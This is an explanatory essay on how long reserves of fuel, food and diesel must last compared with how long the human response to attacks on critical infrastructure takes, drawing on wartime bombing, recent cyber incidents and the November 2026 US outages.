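Germany also had a fuel reserve, but according to the survey, consumption exceeded production from May 1944 and the country practically exhausted its stocks in six months. Monthly output from all the synthetic fuel plants fell from 316,000 tons before the attacks to 17,000 in September. In December the German army launched its Ardennes offensive without enough fuel and hoped to capture some from the Allies. The government put up to 350,000 people, many of them forced labourers, to work repairing, dispersing and rebuilding the plants, but the new underground plants were still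 unfinished when the war ended.

By contrast, the same survey found that attacks on German ball-bearing factories had no measurable effect on essential war production. American bombers attacked the factories at Schweinfurt in October 1943 but lost so many aircraft that they did not return for four months. German managers used the time to disperse machines, redesign equipment to need fewer bearings and draw on stocks. The survey noted that the fuel plants, unlike the bearing factories, came under attack again as soon as they restarted. The interval between attacks was not the only difference, since ball-bearing machines are also easier to move than a fuel works.

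### Draining and refilling an oil reserve

An emergency stock can take years to refill even when nobody is attacking it. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the US government announced that it would sell a million barrels a day from its Strategic Petroleum Reserve for six months. The reserve fell from about 568 million barrels at the end of that month to about 372 million at the end of the year. Further sales that Congress had ordered earlier took it down to about 347 million in July 2023.

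By the end of 2025, stocks had risen to only about 413 million barrels. In nearly two and a half years, the government had replaced 66 million of the 221 million barrels withdrawn since March 2022, or 30%. Stocks fell by about 700,000 barrels a day in 2022 and rose by about 73,000 a day during the refill, so they drained almost ten times as fast as they refilled. At that pace, replacing the remaining 155 million barrels would have taken almost six more years.

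The American oil reserve was still well below its level of four years earlier when the Strait of Hormuz crisis of 2026 began.

The refill was delayed mainly because the government had limited money and wanted to buy when oil was cheap, and because maintenance closed some storage sites for a time. The reserve can take in roughly 685,000 barrels a day, enough to replace all 221 million in about 11 months. During a long crisis, a government would worry less about the price, but it would be competing with every other country trying to refill.

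The 2022 release was meant to lower prices, so it is a weak guide to how fast an attack would drain an oil reserve. It is better evidence about refilling, because unlike the reserve in the worked example, a real one may have to wait for money and a political decision before any new oil arrives.

### Bombs, software and repairs

Engineers can often undo software damage much faster than bomb damage. They can use one clean copy of a controller's software to restore a hundred machines, whereas a spare transformer can replace only one. Most of the shops that lost food in October still had working freezers, and many could reset them the next morning, although Heaton says some had small fires.

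Some cyberattacks leave operators with equipment they can't simply restart. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, describes two wipers, which are programs that destroy data. The attackers also damaged remote terminal units, the devices that carry readings and commands between a site and the grid company. They got in through vulnerable internet-facing equipment, according to a US alert, *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

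There was no blackout, and the wind and solar sites kept generating, although the grid company could no longer monitor or control them remotely. That is reassuring about a single attack, but workers had to travel to the sites to repair or replace the damaged devices. If attackers did this every week, the grid company could run out of spares, just as Ukraine ran short of transformers. The 2015 attack on Ukraine had a similar effect on a smaller scale because the hackers overwrote the built-in software of communication devices at the substations. That damage helps explain why manual operation went on for so long.

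A cyber attacker could time repeat attacks as the Allies did at Leuna. Attacking again when output has recovered to 35% does more harm than attacking while the plant is still closed. The Allies needed reconnaissance flights and clear skies to judge when to return, but an intruder with a foothold in the control system could read the output directly, in any weather. However, while the bombers could use the same kind of bomb on the same building 22 times, a hacker needs an opening that still works, and each attack gives engineers a chance to find and close it.

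That chance is useful only if someone gets to the equipment in time. Suppose 20 technicians have to visit all 700 French shops, each visit takes two hours including the drive, and each technician works ten hours a day. They would need seven days. If the attackers return at the end of day five, they can still attack the equipment in 200 shops. If each visit only resets the temperature, they can attack all 700, and the technicians have to start again.

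## How long does the human response take, and when is a delay enough?

Operators have disconnected a system in about an hour and restarted an undamaged national power grid in under a day, but removing skilled intruders has taken six months or more. A three-day buffer can therefore be long enough for these emergency measures, but even three months may be too short to remove the intruders. A short buffer matters less if people can keep the service running while the intruders are still in the network.

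### The guard and the vault

Engineers who protect buildings have compared delay times with response times for decades. Starting in the 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed methods for checking whether guards would reach a thief before the thief reached the nuclear material. A wall or a lock only delays someone with the right tools. The general rule in *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on building security, is that the total delay should equal the guards' response time, counted from when an alarm or a person first detects the intruder.

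Suppose a thief needs two minutes to cut through a fence, three to force a door and eight to open a vault, and the guards need ten minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the fence detects the thief straight away, the guards have 13 minutes and arrive in time. If the only alarm is on the vault, they have eight minutes and arrive two minutes late. In that case, even a fence that took an hour to cut wouldn't help, because only the delay after detection gives the guards time to arrive.

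Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, brought the idea to computer networks. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, called it time-based security. The clock starts with the attack, so a defence works if

protection time > detection time + reaction time.

In Schwartau's example, a jeweller's alarm detects a broken window in one second and the police take two minutes to arrive. Ordinary glass doesn't delay the robbers, so they have 121 seconds. Glass that held for three minutes would defeat them, and so would a police officer standing outside. For networks, Schwartau preferred to speed up detection and reaction, because nobody can measure how long the protection will hold. A buffer is easier to measure than a firewall because staff can read the level in a diesel tank, though attackers may still change how fast it empties.

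Fast detection doesn't help if nobody can react. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked his own plane and told air traffic control. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort because the Swiss air force was not on duty until 8 a.m.

A large buffer can also delay detection. Suppose a hospital running on generators has four days of diesel and orders more when one day remains. If the supplier's ordering system fails on the first day, staff will find out three days later, with one day left to find another supplier. Phoning the supplier on the first day would give them all four days.

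### Noticing an intruder

People notice within minutes when a pump stops, but they can take days or months to notice an intruder who is preparing to stop it. Mandiant found that the attackers it investigated in 2024 had spent a median of 11 days in a network before anyone detected them. In 57% of cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider. The electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned about Volt Typhoon from an FBI phone call in November 2023, and Dragos later concluded that the group had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days.

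Attackers can now work much faster. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, said that attackers using the AI tool ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). The FBI did not say how common that was.

An operator who finds the attackers' foothold a week before they use it can start responding a week early, with reserves still full. For a hospital with four days of diesel, that week is more time than a second tank of the same size would provide.

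### Attack or malfunction? The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email and office software failed for millions of people. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). About four hours after it ended, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States. Chase Bank and a National Security Agency network then had problems too. Together, the failures looked very much like a campaign. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, counted disruptions on every weekday from Thursday to Tuesday.

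The flight halt is the best-documented case. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes a technical problem that began at about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November and led the agency to stop flights as a precaution. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the problem spread to 17 of 22 regional control centres and that flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The network had stabilised after the contractor, L3Harris, blocked traffic from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas. Engineers restored the service in under five hours without knowing why it had failed.

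Finding the cause took much longer. That night the homeland security secretary said a cyberattack did not seem to be involved, but added that "there's nothing certain right now". At a briefing the next day, the FAA's head still could not give a cause, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Had Not Identified Cause of Nov. 13 U.S. Flight Halt* (2026). On 15 November the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the intelligence agencies had seen none of the usual traces of an attack, but that he was open to the FBI finding something. Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*, reports that technicians had upgraded the Texas site weeks before the Arkansas one, yet both began flooding the network at the same time, which an investigator could easily have taken for coordination.

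On 18 November the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported that the government had found no sign of an attack in the whole series of outages. On 30 November L3Harris attributed the flight halt to an incompatibility between two types of router. Officials therefore took five days to rule out an attack with some confidence, and the contractor took 17 to explain the fault.

These times may be longer than they would be for a real attack, because it is hard to prove that no attacker was involved, whereas a ransom note confirms an attack immediately. Defenders' own precautions can also look like an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said organisations had been taking systems offline to patch them and some did not restart properly. As AI finds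 more flaws, organisations will do more patching, which will cause more of these false alarms.

Mistaking an attack for a fault uses up reserves, as does mistaking a fault for an attack. In the first case, a water company reconnects too early and loses its pumps again. In the second, it puts its operators on double shifts unnecessarily. The public also acts on its own guesses. Price and Cooper (2026) report in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* that even some of the president's allies accused the government of hiding the true cause of the outages. Skinner reports that one activist blamed foreign hackers without evidence and urged people to keep cash at home. Similar advice about food could empty shops during an ordinary software failure.

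### Who may disconnect what

A company that has decided beforehand how to respond can act fast. Colonial Pipeline's staff found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, and a control-centre supervisor ordered a halt. They began closing the pipeline at 5:55 and had shut all 5,500 miles by 6:10. Restarting it took more than five days.

Governments have more people to consult. The FBI leads the federal investigation of major cyber incidents under a presidential directive, while CISA coordinates the defence of mostly privately owned infrastructure. In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the think tank CSIS, points out that CISA has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis. He wants a lead agency with more authority and a physical operations centre where CISA, the FBI, the energy department, the military, the intelligence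 agencies and state and local officials would work side by side. A large attack might cut the phone and video links they normally use.

The November outages neither confirm nor refute his worry. After the FAA's network failed, the main security agencies joined a single call, which was possible because the phones still worked. If the phones failed, a room in Washington would help the agencies talk to one another, but they would still need a way to reach the people who run more than 7,000 American power plants. The government may also be weakening CISA, its lead agency. The proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA's programmes by $707 million, though Congress has yet to decide.

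On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help companies, utilities and local governments withstand AI-driven attacks. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reports that it involves all 55 FBI field offices and runs until 1 March. Its six aims include defending "at machine speed" and having workarounds ready so that operations can continue through disruption. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the campaign also urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. Deciding this in advance takes little effort and could shorten the response by a day.

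Raieste and colleagues would go further and write the authority into law. Under their proposal, defenders could act immediately on systems inside their own country, with a court reviewing the decision afterwards. A regulator could also order an unsafe service to switch to its fallback, much as aviation authorities ground an aircraft type. An official might wrongly isolate a hospital or freeze a payment system. The Estonian group accepts that risk and wants joint exercises so that nobody uses the powers for the first time in a real crisis.

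### Eviction and rebuilding

Evicting the intruders is usually the slowest part of the digital response. Salt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, broke into American phone companies to collect call records and listen to politicians' calls. The FBI began investigating in late spring or early summer 2024. In December, a CISA official said it was impossible to predict when the companies would remove the intruders. At the end of that month, at least six months into the investigation, AT&T and Verizon said their networks were clear. The following July, Leatherman described the group as "largely contained", a weaker claim than saying it had been removed. Senator Maria Cantwell asked both companies for documents to support their statements and later complained that they had not provided them.

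The companies had good reasons to be slow. Their equipment varies in age and manufacturer, the intruders used genuine passwords, and removing one foothold before finding the others would have alerted the intruders. The companies also could not switch off the phone network to search it.

Customers could still make calls throughout, so six months of work to evict the spies used up no reserves. Spies have a reason to keep the service running. A group that wanted to cut off phone service would have given the companies much less time to respond, but it would also have revealed itself sooner.

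Rebuilding can be quicker than hunting for every foothold an attacker has, if a clean copy exists. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 wiped computers throughout Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk nearly lost the records that control who may log in to its computers. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had taken offline before the attack. Dragos's clients took up to about three weeks to recover, and Ireland's health service took 130 days. Neither Maersk nor the Irish health service had an attacker trying to undo its work.

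### Restarting a grid, replacing a transformer

A large power station needs electricity to start its own pumps and fans. To recover from a complete blackout, a process called a black start, engineers begin with the few stations that can start unaided, use them to power a line to the next station, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay in balance. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m., and Spain's operator restored its transmission network by about 4 a.m. the next day, with some help from France and Morocco. By the end of 2026, Britain's operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

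Those times hold only if the controllers respond to commands and the engineers can telephone one another. Each forced trip also means redoing part of the work. If a black start takes 16 hours and an intruder can trip the grid every 12 hours, the engineers will never finish, so they have to isolate the controls first.

Physical damage takes far longer to repair. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that a cyberattack can cause it, when they wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its breakers at the wrong moments. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a new power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Spares can make the wait much shorter if they have already been built and stored. In a 2012 trial, the US government moved three specially designed emergency transformers from St Louis to Houston and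 had them working in less than a week.

### Three days, one week, three months

The table compares these times with three common buffers. "Yes" means the stage would have finished before a buffer of that length ran out, if both had started at the same time.

| Stage | Recorded or required time | Three days | One week | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a service has stopped | Minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
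| Finding a hidden intruder | 11 days (median), over 300 at Littleton | No | No | Usually |
| Ruling out an attack | 5 days (November 2026) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining the fault | 17 days (November 2026) | No | No | Yes |
| Disconnecting | About an hour (Colonial) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evicting a skilled group | At least six months (Salt Typhoon) | No | No | No |
| Rebuilding | 10 days (Maersk), 130 days (Ireland) | No | Rarely | Usually |
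| Restarting an undamaged grid | 16 hours (Spain), up to 5 days (British standard) | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing a large transformer | Under a week with a special spare, 2.5 years without | No | With a spare | With a spare |

If a household had lost its food supply when the FAA's network failed, the European minimum of three days of food would have run out almost two days before the White House announced its finding. The week of food that Sweden advises would have lasted until two days after the announcement.

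The stages can overlap. Crews can restart a grid while investigators are still looking for the cause, as the FAA's contractor did with its network. A buffer doesn't always have to last until the final stage, either. If a water company can notice an attack, disconnect its pumps and run them by hand, the water in its storage tanks has to last only until the operators reach the valves. A hospital that can't get fuel delivered has no similar workaround, so its reserve has to last until deliveries resume.

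### One hundred utilities and twenty teams

The rebuilding times above all come from organisations that got help promptly. Suppose attackers hit 100 water companies on the same day and the country has 20 specialist teams, each of which needs 27 days to clear and rebuild one company's systems. The teams finish the first 20 companies on day 27 and the last 20 on day 135. If every company can run in isolation for 90 days, the teams finish 60 of them in time. The other 40 reach their limit before their systems are rebuilt, even though 90 days is more than three times as long as one rebuild takes.

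The order of repairs can matter as much as the size of the buffers. If 20 of the companies can last only 30 days and the other 80 can last 140, teams that start with the 20 weakest save all 100, but teams that choose at random reach only about four of those 20 in the first round, and the other 16 fail. In practice, a company may get help first because it pays for a priority contract, and a company that can afford one probably also has more spare equipment.

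Sharing information can shorten the queue without adding specialists. If responders learn what tools the attackers use from the first 20 repairs, and each later repair takes 14 days, the last company is back on day 83, within the 90-day limit. This is the best reason for Faulhaber's proposal that Washington fund free exchanges of threat information, which small utilities could use. He acknowledges that existing programmes have had mixed results, partly because companies treat such data as private property. Leatherman made a similar case for calling the FBI early, so that it can warn others.

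The specialists may be busy before the crisis begins. *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks* (Jones, 2026) describes security teams as already overwhelmed.

### When defenders use AI too

AI should shorten the parts of a response that people do at a keyboard. In a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished in August 2025, automated systems patched 43 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, averaging 45 minutes per task. Raieste and colleagues expect AI to sort alerts, connect weak signals from different industries and figure out how old, undocumented programs work.

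It can't drive to a pumping station. Of the 27 days in the example, suppose 18 are computer work and nine are travel, fitting new parts and waiting for someone to decide. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the total falls to

9 + 18 ÷ 10 = 10.8 days.

A three-week fallback, which used to be too short, would now be long enough. A one-week fallback would still be too short even with infinitely fast AI, because nine days of the response would remain.

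The gain is much larger when companies have to queue for repairs. At 10.8 days per repair, the 20 teams finish all 100 companies by day 54 instead of day 135. AI shortens a single repair by about 16 days, but the last companies in the queue recover 81 days sooner.

Automatic defence makes mistakes too. If an AI handles 1,000 alerts a day and wrongly disconnects a healthy system in one of every 1,000, an operator will lose a working system every day. The Estonian group would therefore let AI contain an incident without human approval only if the incident has minor consequences. That is sensible, but incidents that threaten a hospital or a power grid will still need a human decision, so the response to them will speed up least.

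### What is the time worth?

Some planners think a buffer can be decisive because it denies the attacker a quick result. Sweden's advice to households rests on this idea, since a week without queues for food gives the authorities time to organise. Faulhaber likewise argues that a country that gets through the first days can "buy itself time" to decide how to respond. Raieste and colleagues think a sustained campaign against a democracy usually aims to make the country look broken and its government slow, and that people who still have food and light on day four are harder to convince of this.

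The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers forced a British power plant to close for four days this year, without affecting the country's wider supply. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, notes that key details are still unknown, including the type of plant. The rest of the grid evidently covered the loss, but it might not have covered the loss of ten plants. A patient group, or an AI system that costs a few hundred dollars a day to run, may not need quick results.

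John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, is much less hopeful. He told Sabin that attackers will always be faster, while defence depends on budget cycles and years of lawmaking. On this view, a buffer only delays the shortage, because attackers get more done than defenders in the same week. At three hours per break-in, the ARTEX figure, one attacker could get into 56 poorly protected organisations in seven days, while a government might take five of those days to confirm that an attack was under way.

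Gallagher sells automated security, and the delays he complains about last for years, whereas officials can act within hours in a crisis. His argument also holds only if the attacker can use the extra time. Once an operator has isolated its pumps, another week helps its engineers much more than a remote attacker, who can do little to the pumps. But the attacker can use that week against companies that are still connected, so the argument is much stronger for a region than for one well-prepared plant.

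Raieste and colleagues take a third position, that time helps only those who have practised using it. They call an untested fallback "a hope". In 2017 the Estonian government suspended the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. Public services kept working because many people already had another way to prove who they were. South Australia's fallback did not work as planned when a storm blacked out the state in September 2016. The grid operator had paid two power stations to be ready for a black start, which means restarting without outside power, but neither managed it as planned. Engineers had to bring in electricity from neighbouring Victoria.

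Rehearsal can make existing reserves sufficient by shortening the response. If practice cuts a response from ten days to six, a week of supplies is enough. Rehearsal isn't always necessary, since the Ukrainian crews who restored power in 2015 were improvising. Its benefit also fades as trained staff leave. CISA's main national exercise, Cyber Storm, takes place every two years. If a utility replaces a fifth of its staff each year, 36% of its staff will have joined since the last exercise by the time of the next one.

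### Do buffers make people careless?

Buffers might lengthen the response they are meant to cover by making repairs less urgent. The American geographer Gilbert White observed in the 1940s that flood walls encourage people to build on the land behind them, so the rare flood that gets over the wall does more damage. Similarly, a water company that can operate manually for three months might put off replacing its default passwords. Toyota's engineers objected to large stocks of parts for a related reason. A month's supply lets a factory put up with an unreliable machine that it would have to fix if it had only an hour's supply.

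It is unclear how often this happens with emergency reserves, since nobody seems to have measured whether utilities with larger buffers have weaker security. Some Americans had not prepared because they expected responders to help them, which suggests that people can be complacent without any buffer. Removing other people's reserves would not make these Americans more careful. Toyota's method also relies on small, frequent failures that workers can learn from, but a hospital can't let patients go without power to learn about its generators.

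American hospitals normally test their generators by running them for 30 minutes a month and for four hours every three years. Four hours is about 4% of the 96 hours that hospitals have to plan for, so the test will reveal a dead battery but perhaps not a clogged filter or a supplier who can't be reached on a Sunday. A hospital could learn more by cancelling one diesel delivery and timing how long its staff take to notice.
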